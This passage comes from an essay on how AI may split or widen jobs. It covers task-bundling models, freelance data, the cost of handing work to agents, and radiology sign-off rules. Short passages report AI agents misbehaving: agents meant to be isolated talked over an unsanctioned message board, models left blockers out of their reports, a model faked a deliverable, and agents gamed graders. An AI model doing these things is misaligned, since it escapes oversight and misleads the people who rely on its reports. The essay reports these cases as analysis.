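| Interview separate, drafting and negotiation together | 15 | 24 |
| One job | 30 | 30 |

With hand-offs, it is cheapest for one lawyer to interview and draft and another to negotiate, but this costs only 0.5 less than full separation. Combining the first two tasks saves three hours of briefing at a wage of 3, or 9, but adds 8.5 in idle skill. The firm pays 7.5 for interviewing skill that goes unused during the 2.5 hours of drafting and passing on the draft, and 1 for drafting skill that goes unused during the one-hour interview.

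### How AI can loosen or tighten the same job

AI affects both sides of this comparison. Suppose it shortens every hand-off by the same proportion, perhaps by summarising the interview for whoever drafts. Under the same formula, once the cut exceeds about 7%, full separation is cheapest and the interviewer stops drafting.

But if AI first takes over most of the drafting, a person needs only enough skill to check the draft. The skill requirement falls from 1 to 0.2, while the time stays the same. Combining the two tasks then wastes less money, because the firm pays for less unused drafting skill during the interview. Hand-offs would have to shrink by more than about 17% before the firm split the job. If AI instead halved the drafting time, the firm would have even more reason to keep the tasks together, because the lawyer's interviewing skill would go unused for one hour less.

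Reducing the skill that the interview requires has the opposite effect. A less skilled person then gives the briefing, so avoiding the briefing saves less money. If the requirement falls below 2 and everything else stays the same, including the time hand-offs take, the firm separates the two tasks.

Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. If two law firms bought the same drafting software, one might split the job because it had also found a better way to pass on notes, while the other might have more reason than before to keep the job whole.

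Splitting the job can matter far more to workers than to the firm. When hand-offs are about 7% shorter, both arrangements cost the firm 17.9 per client. But full separation takes 8.3 hours of work instead of 5.5, lowers the average hourly wage by about a third, and eliminates the job that pays 4 an hour.

These results rely on skills adding up. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that skills overlap in practice, but say it would be enough to assume that each task requires some skill that no other task supplies. That seems reasonable for a job that combines writing software with selling it, but less so for the lawyer, who could hardly interview clients well without knowing how to draft.

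### Machines that split jobs and machines that widen them

Gans makes the opposite assumption about pay. In the model, tasks lie on a single scale of expertise, and a job's wage depends only on its most expert task. A firm with broad jobs therefore pays experts' wages for easier work. Splitting those jobs into narrower ones adds work, because each person who receives the work has to reconstruct what came before.

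Under this pay rule, with the rest of the law firm example unchanged, hand-offs have to shrink by half, instead of 7%, before the firm splits the job, because the lawyer who interviews earns 3 an hour whether or not she also drafts. Reducing the skill required for drafting to 0.2 now weakens the bundle. A 26% cut in hand-offs is then enough to split it, because the firm wastes more by paying an expensive lawyer to draft when almost anyone could do it. The same AI therefore strengthens or weakens the bundle depending on whether the job's tasks draw on separate skills or on different amounts of one skill.

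Gans also finds that the effect of a machine depends on how it connects to the surrounding work. For example, an insurance adjuster might inspect damaged houses, estimate the cost of repairs and negotiate settlements. If a machine takes over the estimates, accepting ordinary photographs and returning a figure in a standard form, the negotiator can use the figure without knowing how the inspection went. The insurer can then have one person inspect and another negotiate, so the machine's standardised interfaces have, in Gans's terms, split the job.

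The machine might instead give sensible estimates only to someone who has seen the house and knows which damage is old, so the adjuster has to operate it. Gans finds that a job in this position widens if it is in the middle of the scale of expertise and the number of different jobs stays the same. The second condition is restrictive, because adding or removing a kind of job can reorganise the work abruptly. A standardised interface can have the same effect.

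Gans finds that, between such breaks, steady improvements in technology change the contents of jobs much more than they reduce costs through redrawing. Halving a small improvement roughly halves the number of tasks that move between jobs, but it cuts the extra saving from moving them to about a quarter. A firm's costs are therefore a poor indicator of this kind of change, even if its employees notice it.

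The insurer example also illustrates Gans's result that a protected top job may survive while a less expert one disappears. Suppose the insurer's senior examiners settle disputed claims and send routine assessments to a junior assessor. If splitting the senior job is too costly, the insurer may keep it whole and have the examiners use AI to do the routine assessments themselves. The junior assessor would then lose their job, and the firm would no longer have a position in which future examiners learn the work.

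Gans's pay rule implies that when a job's boundaries move, its wage follows its most expert task, as long as the market price of expertise stays the same. Autor and Thompson's finding that pay depends on the expertise left in a job gives this some support. According to MIT's summary, employment fell where wages rose and rose where wages fell. However, these results concern which tasks an occupation lost, and do not establish that firms regrouped the remaining tasks as Gans describes.

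Regrouping can also change which people a job suits. In his essay on the last tenth of a job, Gans imagines a hospital where a radiologist classifies images and consults other doctors, while a technical worker checks quality and oversees the AI models. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine consultation and model oversight in one broad clinical role, which would reward people who are good at both, or keep them separate, which would reward people who excel at one. A study based on the old job boundaries would miss this choice, and Gans warns that it could understate the value of specialised skill where hospitals chose separate roles.

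### Who gains when the mix of tasks shifts

Freund and Mann hold the boundaries of occupations fixed. They estimate how individual workers' pay changes when automation removes one task and workers spend the freed time on the others. They do not explain why the tasks belong together, but they note that most economists may be better at data analysis than at emailing, and that emailing is still part of the job.

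In their model, a worker who loses a task spreads the time over the remaining tasks in proportion to their old shares. Suppose an occupation's four tasks take 20%, 40%, 10% and 30% of the time. If AI takes over the first, the other three take 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. The worker's log wage then changes by an amount common to everyone in the occupation, plus

$$A_1\left(\sum_{j \neq 1} A'_j s_j - s_1\right)$$

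where $A_1$ is the time share of the automated task, $A'_j$ is the new share of task $j$, and $s_j$ is the logarithm of the worker's skill at it. In this example, someone who was 65% more productive at the first task than at the others would lose about 10% of their pay through this second term. Someone who was 65% more productive at the others would gain about 10%. When AI takes over document work, a lawyer who specialised in it can therefore lose while a colleague who is better with clients gains.

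No survey records how good each worker is at each task, so Freund and Mann infer it from wages and career choices. Their example compares software engineers, who write code, with economists, who write both code and prose. If someone has held both jobs, their pay as an engineer indicates their coding skill, and once that is known, their pay as an economist indicates their writing skill. If they have only worked as an economist, that choice suggests their coding was not good enough to make engineering the better option.

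They applied this reasoning to survey data on 6,033 Americans from 1979 to 2018. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category. Only 2% of occupations spent more than half their time on a single category, so in nearly all of them, time could be rebalanced across categories.

For the AI projection, Freund and Mann assume that AI takes over the share of each category that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. They describe this as an "if-then" analysis, so the results do not depend on a forecast of how quickly firms adopt AI. On average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain and workers in highly exposed ones lose. Some automation lets workers concentrate on what they do best, but extensive automation removes the tasks that made the occupation a good choice for them. This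 pattern disappears when Freund and Mann hold the task mix fixed.

The projection describes one scenario, in which language models mainly automate information processing. Social skills and non-routine manual skills, such as those of the skilled trades, become more valuable, and analytical skills become less valuable. Because analytical skills are more common among high earners, low earners gain slightly more. This differs from the common expectation that AI will favour high earners.

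Freund and Mann's estimates of who stays and who leaves have changed between versions of their research. The 2025 version held the prices of each occupation's output fixed. In it, office workers who excelled at processing information left and took pay cuts, while colleagues who were better at coordination or dealing with customers stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to newcomers who had avoided these occupations because they were poor at processing information. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, but largely because different people now worked in them, a difficulty that also arose with travel agents' pay.

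In the June 2026 version, where prices adjust, Freund and Mann find the biggest gains and losses among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose are "trapped" because the occupations they would most likely move to have also become less rewarding for people with their skills. In both versions, being good at the automated tasks is a disadvantage, but the versions differ on whether workers can avoid these losses by changing occupation.

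The model has other weaknesses. Differences between occupations account for 30% of the variation in pay in the data but only 13% in the model, so it may put too much weight on differences between people in the same occupation. It also assumes that everyone supplies a fixed amount of work, which rules out unemployment, and that workers' skills never change. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) estimate a model that includes skill formation and allows AI to simplify tasks as well as automate them. Simplifying a task could help people who are poor at it, even if they still do it themselves.

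Recent wage data give some support to the idea that AI can affect pay without eliminating jobs. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared American occupations within industries. An increase in AI exposure from the 10th to the 90th percentile was associated with a 4.9% fall in wages and no detectable change in employment. In a separate dataset, starting wages fell by 10.8%, and more exposed workers were less likely to change jobs. This lower mobility fits Freund and Mann's account of trapped workers, but weak demand for new staff would also reduce it. Comparing two levels of exposure also cannot test Freund and Mann's prediction that pay first rises with exposure and then falls.

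### New combinations in freelance work

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a November 2026 study by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, looks directly at how tasks are grouped, since wages cannot show whether employers are grouping them differently. The researchers sorted the work clients requested into more than 400 standard tasks. They also had a language model label a posting as AI-related if the client asked for AI skills, required AI tools or wanted help improving AI's output.

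AI-related job postings contained 3.35 tasks on average, compared with 3.19 in other postings. The two groups differed more in which tasks they combined. The researchers called a pair of tasks historically uncommon if fewer than 200 postings had combined them before generative AI. Such pairs made up 8.4% of pairs in the average AI-related posting and 2.4% in the average other posting. AI-related postings still combined tasks in less familiar ways when the researchers compared postings from the same month and category of work that had similar numbers of tasks.

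Clients also offered about 52% more for AI-related fixed-price projects than for other projects in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, while freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. So the larger budgets probably reflect bigger projects more than higher hourly pay.

Some work may have moved from freelancers to their clients. Content writing is a common use of ChatGPT, and Upwork postings for it fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. A shop owner who now writes product descriptions with ChatGPT instead of hiring a freelancer has added a task to her own job. But 20 of the 63 categories of work did not fit the pattern of heavier ChatGPT use going with a falling share of Upwork postings and lighter use with a rising share.

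Data from ChatGPT also suggest that people are trying tasks outside their own occupations. Among work messages that OpenAI could match to an occupation-specific activity, 43.5% concerned tasks traditionally associated with an occupation other than the user's. This percentage counts attempts, so it includes messages from people whose jobs may not have changed. For example, a marketing manager who asks ChatGPT about a contract has not necessarily taken over contracts from the legal department.

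The uncommon pairs are weaker evidence of redrawn jobs than the headline comparison suggests, because they most often joined an AI task to a traditional one. Among pairs of traditional tasks, only 2.2% or 3.4% in AI-related postings were uncommon, depending on how the researchers defined an AI task. That is close to the 2.4% for other postings, although the researchers weighted postings differently in the two calculations. They warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused clients to recombine traditional tasks. So far, clients seem to be adding AI to existing kinds of work more than regrouping the work around it.

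The threshold of 200 postings can also make a combination look new just because one of its tasks is rare. In 98.6% of the uncommon pairs in AI-related postings, each task had appeared in at least 200 earlier postings, so few of the tasks were completely new. But a task that had appeared in exactly 200 earlier postings could form an established pair only with a task that appeared in all 200 of them.

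The study is also descriptive, and clients who post AI-related projects may simply be more ambitious than other clients. A freelance project differs from a job, since a client can combine tasks for a few weeks without deciding what an employee will do for years. The AI-related label covers people who build chatbots as well as people who edit video with AI, and it misses freelancers who use AI without being asked to. Both companies have an interest in the findings, because OpenAI sells AI and Upwork depends on clients continuing to hire freelancers.

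Researchers could make a similar comparison for jobs outside freelance work. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, the study of Chinese job advertisements, classifies tasks by what the work acts on and how the worker does it. Its 32 kinds of subject and 26 kinds of action allow 832 combinations, of which 698 occur in the advertisements. Researchers can use these categories to track which tasks employers ask for together over time. If the wording of the advertisements reflected the work people did, a sustained rise in new pairings of traditional tasks would be better evidence that firms are redrawing jobs than a rise in pairings that include an AI task.

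## Whether agents lower the cost of handing work over

A firm that regroups tasks will tend to divide jobs at the points where handing work over costs little. Garicano and colleagues argue that this cost also determines how much protection a strong bundle gives. If agents have made hand-offs much cheaper, jobs that looked hard to split are becoming easier to split. If they haven't, firms will either keep those jobs whole or wait for AI that can do every task in them.

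Handing a task to an agent takes a person's time in four places. Someone has to state what is wanted, pass on the context, read the agent's report and check the result. Let $h$ be the total time this takes, $T$ the time the person would need to do the task alone, and $q$ the chance that the agent's work is acceptable. If a failed attempt is worthless and the person then does the task from scratch, handing it over saves time on average only if

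$$h < qT$$

If an agent gets an eight-hour task right a quarter of the time, handing the task over is worthwhile only if the hand-off takes less than two hours. Handing work over therefore becomes more worthwhile as agents succeed more often, even if each hand-off takes just as long.

Agents also hand work to one another. This takes little human time, but a mistake in one hand-off can ruin all the work that follows. These hand-offs matter most when a team of agents might replace a whole job.

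### Stating what is wanted

Agents' greatest success with very short instructions is in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. One researcher directed dozens of agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a repeat in which 1,000 agents produced a proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them.

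For the repeat, Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the September proof. It did not tell them how to prove the theorem. Because a statement in Lean has an exact meaning, nobody had to explain what would count as success.

Office work rarely comes with such an exact goal. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. Claude Fable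 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. The examples evidently did not convey everything the designer knew about the style.

Newer models have not clearly solved this problem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. Customers quoted in Anthropic's launch material for Fable and Mythos 5.2 praise Mythos for understanding their intent, but companies choose which testimonials to publish. Agents have made it easier to give instructions when the goal is exact, but for other work a person may still need several rounds of explanation to get what a colleague would have understood the first time.

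### Passing on context

When people hand over work, they summarise what they know and lose some of it. Imas and colleagues point out that copies of one AI model can instead pass on an entire codebase, the intermediate results and everything in the model's working memory. A single agent can also avoid the hand-off by doing a long job itself. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written by early testers, describes a single agent staying coherent over billions of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a run on a software task lasted 19 days without human intervention.

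Large teams still need a way to keep track of who has done what. Claude's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved the problem by moving the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could ask which pieces were ready to work on, and each proof had its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work.

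The team of 1,000 agents used an ordinary shared database, rather than a specialised platform, to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. A team that size contains 499,500 pairs of agents, so a shared record saves a great many messages. The team used about 2 billion output tokens, compared with about 6 billion in the September run, but it also had a newer model and started with the 47 lemmas, which may account for much of the difference. A general-purpose database can therefore be enough to coordinate a large team on this kind of work, though the comparison doesn't isolate the resources used for coordination.

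Agent teams did much worse in 2025. Imas and colleagues summarise a study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) in which teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, with lost context and poor verification among the causes. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order, and that uncoordinated groups amplified early errors up to 17 times. Those models are now well out of date, and the Fermat runs show that newer agents can work together on a far larger project. However, the runs did not repeat the 2025 tests, and a proof that can be split into thousands of separate lemmas is easier to share out among agents than a plan in which every step depends on the last.

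Some of the difficulty remains in 2026. Imas and colleagues cite Ord (2026), who found that adding agents yields roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. They also report that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents trained as a team tend to end up working independently instead of dividing the labour. In their model, an AI-only firm needs a coordination score above 1 for unlimited growth, which would require much better coordination than this.

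The form of the hand-off seems to matter more than the number of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result. They struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with different goals and no clear hierarchy. The 1,000-agent team had one lead and 999 helpers, so it was close to the easier case, whereas a company whose sales, legal and production departments want different things is closer to the harder one.

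Agents can also share context in ways their developers do not want. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. An employer needs agents that can communicate and that pass on the right information.

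When people and agents hand work to each other, the effort saved depends on how much of the context someone has written down. A manager can give an agent a thousand pages as easily as one. But a human colleague also learns from each job, including things nobody thinks to record, and agents seem to be weaker at this. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concludes from a test with a complex board game that AI struggles to learn from experience. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends shared workspaces, which may help by letting agents read a team's discussions directly.

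### Reporting what was done

An agent can describe its work within seconds, and a manager can ask it follow-up questions at any hour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that testers found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 clearer than earlier models in their families. A clear report saves time only if it is also complete, and some of the newest models give less complete reports than earlier ones did.

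In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under "Blocker Deception". Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A firm that relies on such instructions does part of the hand-off once, when it sets up the agent, instead of repeating it for each task.

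Leaving a problem out of a report can waste far more time than it saves. Suppose an agent preparing a tax return cannot open one bank statement and estimates the interest. If the agent reports this, the accountant can look up one figure. If agents sometimes fail to report such estimates, the accountant has to check every figure on every return, even where nothing went wrong.

Reports can also contain what appear to be honest mistakes. While running a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who read only the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion. To find the error, someone had to examine how the agent had set up the experiment.

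A more blatant example comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale built from paid freelance projects. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture client who wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture that it had faked with an image generator. The Center found that agents are generally too optimistic about their own work. It got better results by having another agent act as a demanding client and send the work back for revision. This moves some of the reviewing from people to machines, but the client still has to decide whether to accept the result.

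### Checking the result

Proofs differ most from other work in how they are checked. Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Lean checks a proof automatically, however long it is. In the 1,000-agent run, a grader tested each proof submitted to the shared project, so the agents could build on one another's results without rereading them.

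The Center for AI Safety tried to build an automatic judge for freelance work, an agent that opened and inspected the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center set the judge's threshold so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of human evaluators, then tested it on two new models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. Even if the judge recognised every good project by GPT-5.5, people would have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted.

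The judge's accuracy on the earlier models was to be expected, since the Center had tuned it to them. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between agents. A firm could not use it to decide which finished projects to send to a customer. The Center says this is because checking a building plan or an animation requires skill with the same professional software that agents struggle to use when making one.

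Some everyday checks still take less effort now. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. A researcher can see fairly quickly whether a simple chart is right. Agents have reduced the effort of checking most where a machine can check the work or a person can judge it at a glance.

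### Tests of complete pieces of work

The four parts can offset one another, so a better guide to the total is whether an agent can take a brief and return something usable. On Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the finished tasks if an employee had submitted them. The unmet requirements may be the hard ones, so a score of 65% does not mean 65% of the work is done. In an earlier test by Epoch's Anson Ho, AI failed every task.

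Stronger models appeared within weeks, and Epoch tested them too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that then led its general index of AI capability. Epoch is a single small employer, and it gave the models only one attempt and did not let them ask questions. In an ordinary office, a colleague might have fixed some of the failures with a short correction, though that correction would count toward the cost of handing the work over.

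The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, and scores on it have risen quickly. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

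Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours on the index's 240 projects, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). By the formula above, handing over a project of that length at the original 2.5% success rate would have saved time only if the whole hand-off took less than about 17 minutes. At a 15.8% success rate, the limit is about an hour and 50 minutes, and it would rise to about three and three-quarter hours if a failed attempt still saved a fifth of the work. A client might well brief an agent and check its work within that time, so some hand-offs may already be worthwhile even though most attempts fail.

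Agents' work still needs a lot of checking. At a success rate of 2.5%, someone would have had to examine 40 deliverables on average to find one that was good enough, and at 15.8% the number is still more than six. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the agent could avoid most of this checking, but a project's length does little to predict that. The Center found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

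### What proofs and code can show about other work

The Fermat project had almost everything that makes work easy to hand over. The goal was exact, the work split into pieces that a machine could check, and agents could build on a proved lemma without knowing how others had produced it. A lawyer who takes over a negotiation, by contrast, needs to know what the other side has already hinted at. Gans's theory predicts that standardised interfaces like those in the Fermat project will split jobs.

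Code has some of these advantages. Programs have defined inputs and outputs, and a developer can run tests on them, but tests cover only the requirements someone thought to write down. Even on MirrorCode, the programming benchmark that included the 19-day run, the best model in June 2026 solved 56% of the tasks. The length of that run also doesn't indicate how long a task AI can handle in other fields. Longer coding tasks tend to be harder for AI, so a model that can handle long ones can usually handle short ones, but the Remote Labor Index shows no such link between length and difficulty across freelance work.

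Imperfect automatic checks may even become less useful as agents improve. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. This gap is small with a proof checker, because a proof that passes is correct, but it can be large with a customer-satisfaction score or an automated review of a report. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence about tasks with an exact goal and a complete check, but weak evidence about diagnosis, negotiation or design.

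Firms can sometimes give ordinary work more of these features. An insurer could define what a damage estimate must contain and compare each estimate with the eventual repair bill. That would make estimates easier to hand over, but the insurer would have to pay for the redesign. The repair bills would also arrive too late for the insurer to catch the first mistakes.

### Measuring the same workflow before and after

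None of these tests directly measures how much it costs to take a task away from a person who used to do it along with others. To find out, researchers could follow the same workflow before and after a firm introduces agents, recording the human time spent on each part of the hand-off. Returning to the tax example, where splitting the accountant's job paid only if separation took less than 18 minutes, the records might look like this (the figures are invented):

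| Part of the hand-off | Minutes per return before agents | Minutes per return with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what is wanted | 6 | 6 |
| Passing on context | 14 | 3 |
| Reading the report | 4 | 1 |
| Checking the result | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 22 |

Passing on context now takes just over a fifth as long as it did, but checking takes twice as long, and the total is still above 18 minutes. A study that timed only the exchange of context would wrongly suggest that the job had become easy to split.

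The threshold also falls as AI gets better at helping an accountant who keeps both tasks. Researchers would therefore need to compare the split job with the whole job done by a person using AI, ideally assigning cases to the two at random. Independent experts should judge the results without knowing which arrangement produced them, and the study should last long enough to catch errors that appear late.

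It should also count the hand-offs in each case. Dessein and Santos's theory implies that easier communication can lead people to depart from the plan more often, so total hand-off time could rise even as each hand-off gets shorter. If the total fell below the threshold with quality unchanged, the bundle would have become weak. If the total stayed the same while agents succeeded more often, firms would still hand over more work, because each hour spent on hand-offs would save more hours of human work.

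## Whether liability and authority keep people in the job

Even if a hospital could hand its scans to an AI without losing time or context, it would still need someone to answer for the diagnosis. Garicano treats this need as a further protection for human work, and argues in Silicon Continent that looking at bundling alone understates how protected that work is. He describes an organisation as a coalition of people with legitimate but conflicting goals. Someone has to decide which goals to sacrifice, because they cannot all be met.

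Contracts cannot settle every question in advance. A building contract may set a March deadline without covering what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Whoever decides holds what the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called *residual decision rights*, the authority over whatever contracts and procedures leave open. Garicano thinks this authority depends more on a person's standing than on intelligence. Other people must be able to sue, dismiss or blame whoever holds it, and must accept the decision as legitimate even when they dislike it. He sees meetings partly as rituals that show people the process is fair.

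Garicano also draws on Kenneth Arrow's work on trust. People who hold information often have reasons to distort it, and a buyer cannot inspect it before paying, because inspecting it means already having it. Trust limits the distortion, and he defines trust as the expectation that someone who breaks a promise will still be around to suffer the damage to their reputation. A manager who will deal with the same supplier next year has a reputation to protect, but he argues that an AI agent does not. This point is less convincing than the rest, because the agent's developer has a reputation to lose, and a model that thousands of firms use builds up a record faster than any manager could.

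Even if liability and authority do keep people in the job, they keep its tasks together only where the person accountable for a result also has to do the work behind it. A chief executive, for example, is accountable for thousands of tasks that other people do.

### Law, liability and legitimacy

A firm might need a person's name on a decision for several reasons, and one can disappear while the others remain. A *legal requirement* reserves a task for someone with a licence, or makes payment depend on that person's involvement, and lasts until a legislature or regulator changes it. *Contractual liability* determines who pays when something goes wrong, and one party can pay another to take it on. *Legitimacy*, which no waiver or insurance policy can create, is the willingness of patients, employees or citizens to accept a decision because of who made it.

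Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a reason other than blame for giving people authority, which is that it motivates them to learn about the case. A radiologist who knows that the AI will decide has less reason to look into the patient's history. An employer may therefore leave the decision to a person even if the AI's choices would be closer to what the employer wants.

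### Radiology ten years after Hinton's prediction

In 2016, Hinton gave his warning about radiologists a deadline of five years, or ten at most, which has now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since the warning. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 positions, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since clarified that he was speaking only about image analysis.

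Many radiologists spend a minority of their time analyzing images. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and changing how technologists carried out a scan. One reader of the article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing except read images. Bundling does little to protect these radiologists' jobs, so they would be a good group for measuring the effect of sign-off rules.

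The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes assistive software, which requires a licensed physician to read the scan and sign the chart, from autonomous software, which does not. Developers of autonomous software must meet a much higher standard, which includes proving that it will reject scans it cannot read reliably. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. For mammograms, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* require the interpreting physician to hold a state licence and read at least 960 examinations every two years.

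These rules are not the only reason radiologists have kept their jobs. Mousa points out that most of the software approved by 2025 looked for one condition in one type of image, and that its accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital where it had not been trained. Demand for scans also grew as the population aged. Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. No law reserves that work for licensed people, but a wrongly deleted post also does far less harm than a missed tumour, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the law.

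### One reader instead of two

A trial in Sweden provides better evidence of what a sign-off requirement protects, because the AI changed how many people read each image. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

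Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Chance could explain that difference, but the result met the trial's requirement that AI support not be appreciably worse. Earlier results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

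If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut reduces two readings per woman to about 1.12, so roughly one woman in eight still had a second reader. A rule that a physician must read every mammogram would have allowed the trial's cut, which was close to the 50% maximum possible under that rule. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same rule leaves no second reader to remove. Such a rule can therefore protect nearly all the reading work in the United States, but only about half of it in a country that uses two readers.

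*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of 115,973 mammograms, reports a smaller saving. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with Google's AI cut reading time by 32% and detected 17.7% more cancers. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate it because the new cases differed from the earlier ones.

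Hospitals can keep as many radiologists even if AI reduces the time spent reading scans. If a hospital's radiologists spent 36% of their time on images and AI cut all of that reading by 44%, their total working time would fall by about 16%. The number of scans would have to rise by 79% to fill the freed time. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital systems. One in Vancouver found that productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Breast screening in Sweden has less room to grow, because the country invites women aged 40 to 74 at regular intervals and faster reading does not add anyone to the list. For now, breast radiologists are scarce there, so the freed hours will probably go to other patients.

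Some hospital executives would like to remove the remaining reader from most cases. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the rules allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that Katz wants AI to read first and radiologists to check only the abnormal results. If AI flagged one mammogram in ten, screening 1,000 women would take 100 human readings, compared with 1,120 under the Swedish trial's arrangement and 2,000 under standard double reading.

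The federal minimum of 960 examinations could then concentrate the work among fewer radiologists. If ten radiologists each read 1,500 mammograms every two years and AI left them a tenth of the total, the whole group would have 1,500 to read. That would be enough to keep only one of them qualified, unless the regulator changed how it counts readings.

Katz's statement is good evidence that rules are holding back at least one large employer, but weak evidence that AI is ready. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Another hospital chief on the panel, David Lubarsky, had praised AI's accuracy on negative results from women at lower risk. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he later said that people had misrepresented his position, which concerned only that group. Rad AI sells software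 to radiologists, so it has an interest in the question.

### Where the law has moved

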